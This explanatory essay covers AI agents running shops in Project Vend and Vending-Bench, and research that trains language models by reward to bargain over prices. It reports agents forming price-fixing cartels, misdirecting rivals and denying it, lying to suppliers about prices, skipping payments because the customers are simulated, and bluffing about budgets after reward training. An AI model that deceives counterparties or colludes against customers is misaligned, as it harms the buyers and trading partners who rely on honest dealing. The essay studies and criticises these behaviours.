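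## Agents that run a business: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

An agent that runs a shop has to haggle with suppliers over what it pays and set prices for customers, some of whom will ask for a discount. Project Deal gave each agent a week and a few belongings to trade, but a shop has to stay solvent for months, and its deals affect one another. If the agent gives one customer a discount, others will hear of it and ask for the same. If it forgets which supplier offered the best price, it loses the benefit of its earlier haggling.

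A shop's profit is easy to measure, but it depends on more than bargaining. Suppose a vending machine sells 20 cans of soda a day at $2.50 each. An agent that talks its supplier down from $1.35 to $1.00 a can earns an extra $2,555 over a year. It would earn the same extra amount by finding a supplier who already charges $1.00, and it would lose the whole gain if it left the machine empty for about 12 weeks.

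### Project Vend's first month

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, emailed wholesalers and talked to employees on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also posed as the wholesalers.

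The shop lost money, partly through basic bargaining errors. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it kept that price after a customer pointed this out.

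Claudius also gave way when employees pressed it. They talked it into issuing discount codes, used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and got some items for free, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

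Claudius could discuss what was wrong with the discounts but still gave them, so it seems to have had the relevant skill and not used it. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The company proposed stronger prompts and better tools, and in the longer term, reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. That would be training specifically for bargaining if the reward depended on the shop's profits.

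### What changed in the second phase

By the end of the second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a business with a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius a web browser for comparing suppliers, software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

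Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from each change, but it says one of the most effective was making Claudius research an item's cost and delivery time before giving a quote. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became realistic. This gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, because a good shopkeeper would check an item's cost without being told to.

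A new supervising agent, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed little. Anthropic introduced it as a chief executive to set sales targets and stop Claudius from giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it was prone to the same mistakes. A merchandise agent called Clothius did better and made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes.

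Anthropic says its employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may not be due to changes in the agent. To isolate the effect of the newer models, Anthropic would have had to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones.

Even with these changes, the agents were easy to exploit. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of its estimated price range, and offered to pay the difference if the price rose. The shop would have lost $60 if onions had reached $0.80, and it was charging nothing to take that risk. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them a 1958 law bans onion futures.

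Anthropic then gave Claudius to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### Real businesses in 2026

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gave Fortune (2026) a much more positive account of the office shop. He said it was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company runs these agents, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published figures for a third phase, so his claims are hard to check.

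Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The money would cover only 13 months' rent, but the founders say they want to find out what the agent can and can't handle.

Some newer AI-run businesses are doing badly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up and run real businesses, competing to make the most profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503. These results suggest that the office shop was an easy case, but they don't contradict Petersson, because starting a business is harder than selling snacks in an office and young companies often lose money.

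### A simulated year of selling drinks

It's hard to compare models in real shops because the customers and products keep changing, so Andon Labs built a simulation in which every model runs the same vending machine. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some. Consistency was a bigger obstacle than haggling at this stage. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them.

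Andon Labs made bargaining more important in the next version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, paying a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches for suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and then try to switch to a worse one, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Suppliers also go out of business, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

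An agent that trusts its suppliers does badly in this simulation. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, GPT-5.1 paid one supplier that turned out to have closed, and bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an outside summary of the benchmark. The table compares this with recent models' scores, most of which come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The figure for Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record until February 2026, comes from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

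| Developer | Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | 6% |
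| xAI | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 12% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

Newer models generally earn more, and Andon Labs calculates that the record has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, which is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn. Linear projections are unreliable that far ahead, and the estimate is less reliable than a human player's score would be.

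The exceptions don't fit well with a simple by-product view. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 earned about half as much as Opus 5. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each score is an average of only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 on either side of Opus 5's average, so Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is little evidence that it performs better.

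Andon Labs says the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy stock cheaply. Some get low prices by negotiating persistently and others by finding better suppliers, so a high score doesn't necessarily come from skill at haggling.

### Price agreements between rival machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent is still scored on its own balance.

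Competition gives the agents a reason to fix prices. Suppose two of them buy water at $1 a bottle and have 20 customers a day between them. If both charge $3, each sells ten bottles and makes a $20 profit. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and takes every customer, it makes $30 and the other makes nothing. If a price war then pushes both down to $1.50, each makes $5. Both gain from agreeing to charge $3, but either could make more for a while by breaking the agreement.

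Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large mark-up to competitors who were desperate for stock.

Later Claude models did not steadily improve or worsen in this respect. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less money than earlier models. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

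Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi broke one. Opus 5 still did not finish first in the July round, for which TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

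In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, 27% less than it earned when it had the location to itself.

### Lying to suppliers

Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

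Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. Grok 4.7 also refused most customer refunds, and Opus 5 paid out only $8.54 over six arena games.

The agents' instructions probably encourage this behaviour, since they make profit the primary goal and tell the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance. But they don't make it inevitable: Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied, and Opus 5.5 turned down cartels. Claudius also had instructions to make a profit, but it gave away tungsten cubes. These comparisons change the model and keep the instruction to pursue profit, so measuring the instruction's effect would require running the same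 model again with an added sentence forbidding lies and price agreements.

### Whether this counts as bargaining well

Judged only by the agent's share of the surplus, inventing a soda price was a success, because it cut the agent's cost by a quarter. A cartel also creates value for all its members, but the customers who pay $3 for water take no part in the negotiation. If we count them as parties, a price agreement mostly moves surplus from buyers to sellers, and it destroys some whenever the higher price leads a customer not to buy.

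Lying may also work better in the simulation than it would in a real business. A real wholesaler can ask to see an invoice, check with other wholesalers or stop supplying a customer who cheats. Businesses that agree to fix prices can be taken to court. An agent that won its discounts by deception could therefore do much worse in a business that deals with the same people for years.

Some models may also behave worse because the customers are simulated and nobody will be hurt. Slides from a 2026 talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It is unknown how often the model would reason this way about real customers.

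Speculation on financial markets is still further from bargaining. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest, language models traded with real money. A trader on an exchange takes or refuses the going price and can't question the other side, persuade them, or add a warranty to make a deal work. Short runs also reveal little about trading skill. A trader whose skill adds 10% a year should gain about 0.4% from it in two weeks. The price of a volatile asset can easily move by 10% in that time, so the winner of a short contest may just have bet on the right asset.

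### General ability, better tools or practice at running shops

Better tools and prompts clearly account for some of the improvement in Project Vend. They can't explain why scores differ in Vending-Bench 2, where the models play under the same rules and instructions. Those differences must come from the models, and so from some part of their training.

That training may not have involved shops. In the same talk, Petersson asked whether abilities that models develop through training on code transfer to finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices (AI Engineer, 2026). The early models' failures suggest that some do, because those models forgot orders and lost track of what they were doing, and long programming tasks should train a model to avoid both. Scores may therefore have risen more because models keep better records than because they haggle better.

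Developers could also have trained their models on simulated businesses. Anthropic says it did not specifically train a new model to be a shopkeeper for the second phase of Project Vend, but the ordinary training of Sonnet 4.5 may have included some buying and selling. Anthropic's statement also doesn't cover later Claude models or those of other companies.

A developer would have reasons to train for this benchmark, since the final balance can be used directly as a training reward and a high score is good publicity. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised that result. Such training might produce a jump like Grok's rise from $35 to $10,537 in four versions, but we would also expect that jump if xAI had only fixed whatever made Grok 4.3 fail during a long run.

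General improvement at long tasks seems more likely to be the main cause, but the final balances aren't enough to confirm this. Comparing what each model paid the same supplier for the same can of soda would help.

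## What reinforcement training on prices adds: a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to haggle

A shop's final balance depends on stock, deliveries and refunds as well as haggling. To isolate haggling, researchers can train a model by rewarding it only for the deals it makes, then compare it with the same model before that training. The size of the gain suggests how much haggling skill the model had not learned from general training.

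### Rewarding points instead of imitation

In one of the first experiments of this kind, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech paid people to divide up books, hats and balls in online chats, and collected 5,808 conversations. The full set of items was worth ten points to each player.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had it bargain with a frozen copy of itself and trained it to favor choices that led to a higher score than usual. They also tried a planning step in which the network drafted ten replies before each message, simulated five endings to the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

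| Version of the network | Average points against the imitator | Average points against people | Deals reached with people | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Rewarded for points | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rewarded, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reward training helped the agent a lot against the imitator. Against people, the trained agent won slightly more points per deal but reached so many fewer deals that the average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues claim that their reward-trained agents outperformed the imitators against humans, which is true of points per deal and of scores relative to their partners', but not of average scores.

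The trained network often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen copy, but many people preferred to leave with nothing. The network also learned to feign interest in items it didn't value, although training had rewarded it only for points, not for deception. In one game, only the hats were worth anything to it, but it began by asking for the books as well. When its partner objected, it gave up the books, took both hats and scored the maximum ten points.

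Lewis and colleagues froze the practice partner because the two copies' messages drifted away from human language when both learned at once. They also returned to imitation training after every four rounds of reward training to keep the network's English recognisable.

### A planner for Diplomacy and a market without words

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent whose language model was trained without any reward. Cicero played a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at once. Its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, learned to write messages by imitating players in about 40,000 online games. A separate planner, trained partly by playing against itself, chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them.

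The researchers penalised Cicero's planner for departing too far from how people play. An earlier program that learned only from playing itself had done badly with human allies, because it didn't play as they expected. With this penalty, Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

We can learn little from Cicero's success about whether rewards can teach a model to persuade. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had Cicero play two dozen more games with people and concluded that it won through strategy but was still weak at persuasion and deception. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents a way for any language model to play the game, cites their finding as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

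Agents can also learn to trade without language or human examples. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put agents in a simulated world where they could produce goods, swap them and consume the ones they liked. The agents learned to barter, and their prices responded to supply and demand. Some became merchants, buying goods where prices were low and carrying them to where prices were high. But this behaviour depended on design choices such as the available trading actions and the rewards.

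Johanson and colleagues explain why such learning is hard to start. Reinforcement strengthens behaviour that already occurs now and then, so a trainer who rewards a pigeon only for bowling may wait a very long time to give the first reward. A modern language model's pretraining text includes people haggling, so the model will sometimes make a low offer unprompted, which reinforcement can then strengthen.

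### Training a buyer on Amazon prices

Liu and colleagues built on this head start by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer, without any dialogues to imitate. They gave it a product, a budget, an instruction to pay as little as possible, and the reward described earlier, (budget − price) / |budget − cost|, clipped to between −1 and 1. Talks that end without a deal earn 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the talks stop and it earns −1.

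One test product was a men's cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so there was $32.76 of surplus to divide. The trained model bought it for $30 and earned

(56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 26 / 32.76 ≈ 0.79

Before training, the same model opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56, told the seller this was its maximum budget, and bought the cologne at that price, earning a reward of 0.

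The buyer was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. In each round, the buyer negotiated for 64 products, eight times each. Suppose its eight attempts to buy the cologne earned 0.30 on average. Training would then make the messages in an attempt that earned 0.79 more likely, and those in an attempt that earned 0 less likely. Other methods train a second model to predict the reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. Over 60 rounds, the buyer took part in about 30,700 negotiations and could send at most six messages in each.

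The seller was an untrained copy of the same Qwen model. It was given its cost and instructed to get a high price. Because it could still make mistakes, a program intercepted any reply that would have sold below cost. Without this check, the buyer might have learned to confuse the seller into selling at a loss, which would have earned a high reward without teaching the buyer any skill that works elsewhere.

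Liu and colleagues trained the model on 802 Amazon product listings with price histories and kept another 128 for testing. They did not penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, whereas *Deal or No Deal?* and Cicero both needed some way to keep their agents close to human behaviour. The messages in their sample conversation remain readable, perhaps because an ordinary language model on the other side has to understand them.

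### Four phases of learning

The buyer improved unevenly. In the first 12 rounds, it learned to open with much lower offers and almost stopped exceeding its budget, and its share of the surplus rose.

From round 12 to round 20, the model's opening offers were so low that sellers kept refusing and talks dragged on without a deal. The few deals it made were very profitable, but the failed talks offset those gains, so the average reward stopped rising.

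Between rounds 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. In the last 30 rounds, it lowered them again, but this time it kept closing about 90% of deals.

Liu and colleagues credit this last improvement to "advanced persuasion", but they have little evidence that the buyer's words made the difference. In the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer offered $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, which revealed roughly what it would accept. The buyer then offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30 and claimed it could go no higher. That was false, because its budget was $56. Like the network that pretended to want books, the buyer was rewarded for the result and found that bluffing helped to get it.

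A buyer that sent the same three offers without any argument might also have paid $30. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the trained model's offers and replacing its words with neutral ones. The length of the talks isn't clear evidence of persuasion either. The main text describes longer conversations in the last phase as a sign of persuasion, but the appendix reports that talks over possible deals were longest around round 20 and later levelled off at a shorter length.

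### The gain on new products

Liu and colleagues tested each buyer four times on each of the 128 held-out products. The table shows some of the results. The share of surplus is calculated from completed deals only.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus | Went over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0.0% |
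| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 235B | 0.112 | 79.3% | 0.168 | 2.3% |
| Qwen 30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.113 | 51.6% | 0.090 | 6.5% |

Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average reward by 0.75. Model size had a much smaller effect. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters earned only 0.22 more than the one with 4 billion. Kimi-K2-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, earned less than half as much as the trained model.

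Roughly a fifth of the improvement came from obeying the budget and the format, which GPT-5.4 already did. The rest came from closing more deals at much lower prices. The estimate assumes that, without penalties, the untrained model would have earned about 0.18 instead of 0.013 from the same deals at the same prices.

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4. They describe the model as "more than doubling" the reward and surplus of frontier models, including GPT-5.4, but its reward and surplus in this test were each about 1.9 times GPT-5.4's. In the results section, they more accurately describe the reward as nearly double.

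A more serious problem is that the buyer had trained against the same seller used in this test. The products were new, but the trained buyer had already bargained with this seller tens of thousands of times, while GPT-5.4 had never done so. The buyer may have learned how low a price this particular model will accept and how many refusals it takes to get there. It may therefore lose much of its advantage over GPT-5.4 against a different seller.

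### A seller it had never met

Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the buyers against a GPT-5.4 seller with reasoning effort set to high. As buyers, the trained Qwen model earned an average reward of 0.408, GPT-5.4 earned 0.182, and the untrained Qwen model earned −0.274.

Much of what the trained buyer learned from one weak seller also worked on a far more capable one, so familiarity with the original seller explains at most part of its success. With the new seller, its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.36 to 0.23, but GPT-5.4's own reward also fell by more than half, so the new seller was harder for everyone. Relative to GPT-5.4's reward, the trained buyer's grew from 1.9 times as large to 2.2 times.

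Nearly half of the trained buyer's 0.68 gain over the untrained model came from staying within budget. The untrained buyer went over budget in 32.4% of its talks with GPT-5.4, and the trained one never did. A frontier model that already stays within its budget couldn't get this part of the gain from training.

The published table also gives the trained buyer the same value, 0.408, for its reward and its share of the surplus. These should differ, because the buyer reached a deal in only 75.0% of its talks, and the reward counts failed talks as zero while the share is supposed to leave them out. A share of 0.408 would imply a reward of about 0.31, and a reward of 0.408 would imply a share of about 0.54. The appendix lists 0.4081 in both columns, with the same margin of error. GPT-5.4's row has the same problem.

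The most likely explanation is that the share column in this table counts failed talks as zero. This fits another of the paper's tests, where the trained buyer's reward and share were nearly the same (0.695 and 0.699) although nearly a quarter of the talks failed. If this explanation is right, the rewards are correct and the trained buyer kept about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed. If the shares are correct instead, its reward was about 0.31 and GPT-5.4's was about 0.17, so it still had a large lead.

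If every product offered $100 of joint surplus and the published rewards are correct, the trained buyer gained at the seller's expense and also reduced the total surplus. It closed 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer.

| Buyer | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Lost to failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, trained | $41 | $34 | $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | $18 | $73 | $9 |

The trained agent leaves the person it represents $23 better off per product, but the two parties together are $16 worse off. When price is the only term, bargaining harder can only move surplus between the parties or destroy it. The reward gives the buyer no credit for the seller's gains, so we would expect this result. It also matches what happened in 2017, when tougher bargaining drove people away, though Liu and colleagues didn't test their buyer on people.

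### Sellers who beg, insult or refuse

In another test, the researchers added a paragraph to the original seller's instructions to make it beg for a better price, insult the buyer or refuse to lower its price. The main text and the appendix give different results for GPT-5.4 against two of these sellers, so the table includes both sets.

| Seller | Trained model's reward | GPT-5.4's reward, main text | GPT-5.4's reward, appendix | Deals reached, trained model and GPT-5.4 |
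|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 76.6% and 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | 0.227 | 73.2% and 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | 0.026 | 40.0% and 6.6% |

The trained model earned the most in every case, but the size of its lead is less certain. Against the unyielding seller, its share of the surplus was more than eight times GPT-5.4's according to the main text, but about four times according to the appendix figures. Against the insulting seller, the lead is more than three times in the main text and about twice in the appendix. When the seller begged, the trained model earned more than double the surplus of the strongest other models according to the main text, but its share was 0.70 and GPT-5.4's was 0.42.

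GPT-5.4's reward fell only from 0.402 to 0.380 when the seller begged, and it kept less than half of the surplus in both cases. This is some evidence against the idea that general models overpay mainly to help a desperate stranger. The trained model lost more deals to the begging seller than to the ordinary one, perhaps because it kept pushing for a lower price while the seller kept asking for more.

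### One seller and several buyers

Real sellers often have several people interested in one item and must decide whom to spend time on. In a follow-up study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and four co-authors studied this problem by training the same Qwen model, this time as a seller. It negotiated with three buyers in separate chats, and no buyer could see the others' offers. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it couldn't haggle fully with everyone.

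One buyer could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%, but the seller didn't know which was which. The researchers made every buyer open at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller couldn't tell them apart by their first offers. The buyers were copies of the model that had learned to haggle in the first study.

The seller's reward for a deal was

*R* = min{1, (*P* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*)}

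where *P* is the agreed price, *C* is the seller's cost and *L* is the list price. A seller that made no deal earned 0, and one that offered to sell below cost earned −1. One item was an organiser for a baby's stroller, with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained seller talked to only one buyer and sold it for $19, a reward of about 0.02. The trained seller asked all three for the full list price, saw which one raised its offer, and sold to that buyer for $32.50, a reward of 0.85.

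That buyer would have paid up to $38.37, so the joint surplus was $19.62 and the seller's true share of it was 0.70. The reward uses the list price instead of the buyer's limit, so rewards in this study aren't comparable with those in the first.

The seller learned in stages, as the buyer had. In the first 12 steps it stopped selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of its negotiations. It then learned to close more deals, though at prices near cost. It started to get high prices and to find the richest buyer only after step 30.

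The table shows the model's results on new products, first under these conditions and then in a harder test of whether its skills carry over.

| Seller | Reward, three buyers | Deals | Sold to the richest buyer | Reward, five buyers | Deals | Sold to the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 0.540 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% | 0.400 | 95.1% | 46.5% |
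| Qwen 30B, untrained | −0.151 | 35.5% | 57.1% | 0.059 | 73.7% | 56.4% |

When there were three buyers, the trained seller earned nearly five times as much as GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 talked to almost every buyer but usually didn't sell to the one who could afford the most. This suggests that general training taught GPT-5.1 little about finding the best trading partner.

The test with five buyers makes the gap look less fundamental. The researchers allowed nine messages, drew each budget at random from the full range and let the buyers choose their own opening offers. The trained seller's reward barely changed, but GPT-5.1's more than tripled, and the gap shrank from 0.46 to 0.14. The researchers attribute the smaller gap mainly to the opening offers, since the highest one now came from the richest buyer 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning found the richest buyer almost as often as the trained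 seller did, even though it talked to barely more than one buyer on average.

Much of the original gap therefore came from conditions that hid the buyers' budgets and that the trained seller had practised in. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. The trained seller again earned more but closed far fewer deals.

The buyers in the five-buyer test probably haggled in much the same way, because they all came from three points in a single training run, ten rounds apart. The study shows that the seller could cope with different budgets and more buyers, but it doesn't show that the seller could handle people or other companies' models. GPT-5.1 is also older than GPT-5.4, which the first study used.

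### What the gap means for the by-product view

These results are the strongest evidence so far against the idea that general training is enough to make a model bargain well. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at most tasks, but it left more than half of the surplus with a weak seller even when it was told to pay as little as possible. The Qwen model learned to keep most of the surplus from a few tens of thousands of practice negotiations.

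But GPT-5.4 may not have been the best untrained haggler available. In TERMS-Bench, the price negotiation test with a programmed opponent, it won 0.53 of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 0.69 and the newer GPT-5.5 won 0.61. Liu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models. If the same differences held against their seller, the best untrained model would have been noticeably closer to the trained one, and frontier models released since may have narrowed the gap further.

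Some of the gap may also be skill that GPT-5.4 has but doesn't use. The buyers' instructions named the goal but gave no tactics. The Qwen model first learned to open low, which a user could suggest in one sentence. How low to open without losing the deal is harder to put in a prompt, and the Qwen model needed most of its training to learn it. Liu and colleagues could have measured how much of the gap was unused skill by adding the trained model's tactics to GPT-5.4's instructions.

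The gain from training also depends heavily on the task. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma models to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, scores rose by at most 0.09 on a scale where the best contract earns 1. The two scales aren't equivalent, and the Gemma models started from a better position, but the difference in gains is still large. A buyer that bargains only over price can do well by learning to open low, concede slowly and stop before the other side leaves. A model negotiating many terms also has to work out which ones the other side cares about, and a reward for the final result is much less useful for learning this.

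A direct test would apply Liu and colleagues' training to a frontier model. The by-product view predicts a much smaller gain than the 0.75 they measured. The gain would have to be somewhat smaller in any case, because a model that starts at 0.40 can gain at most 0.60. If the model's score still rose to around 0.77, that would suggest that even a very capable model had a lot to learn from being rewarded for results.

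## Where bargaining training falls short

Rewarding a model for good deals doesn't always make it a better bargainer. The 30-billion-parameter buyer that Liu and colleagues trained improved greatly, but Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that two smaller Qwen models were almost no better after reward training than before any training.

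### Rewards that undid the gains from imitation

Bergemann and colleagues had models haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon for up to ten rounds. Neither side knew the other's price limit, and in about 35% of cases no price was acceptable to both. The prompts included tactical advice for every model, such as opening with an ambitious offer.

The researchers trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. They first had copies of DeepSeek-R1 haggle with each other, and trained the Qwen models to imitate a filtered set of these negotiations. They then had the Qwen models play buyer or seller against GPT-4.1, and trained them with GRPO, the method Liu and colleagues used for their buyer.

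The table shows how each version did when bargaining against GPT-4.1 over 400 products for which a deal was possible. It also shows results on the same products for three frontier models from 2025 that were not trained to bargain. The shares of surplus cover completed deals only.

| Agent | Deals as buyer | Share as buyer | Deals as seller | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, untrained | 70.0% | 0.22 | 80.0% | 0.33 |
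| Qwen 8B, imitation | 86.3% | 0.41 | 70.3% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 8B, imitation and rewards | 69.8% | 0.20 | 78.3% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 14B, untrained | 97.3% | 0.23 | 97.3% | 0.39 |
| Qwen 14B, imitation | 71.8% | 0.45 | 49.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen 14B, imitation and rewards | 95.5% | 0.22 | 99.0% | 0.40 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.3% | 0.27 | 95.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 0.39 | 95.0% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 98.3% | 0.56 | 96.8% | 0.80 |

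After training to imitate DeepSeek-R1 dialogues, the Qwen models kept about as much of the surplus per deal as GPT-4.1 did, but they usually closed fewer deals than before. Bergemann and colleagues say the models learned from the dialogues to be selective. A seller that refuses weak offers gets a better price from buyers who give in but loses the buyers who don't. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter buyer, which had been so weak that learning to negotiate coherently raised both its deal rate and its share of the surplus.

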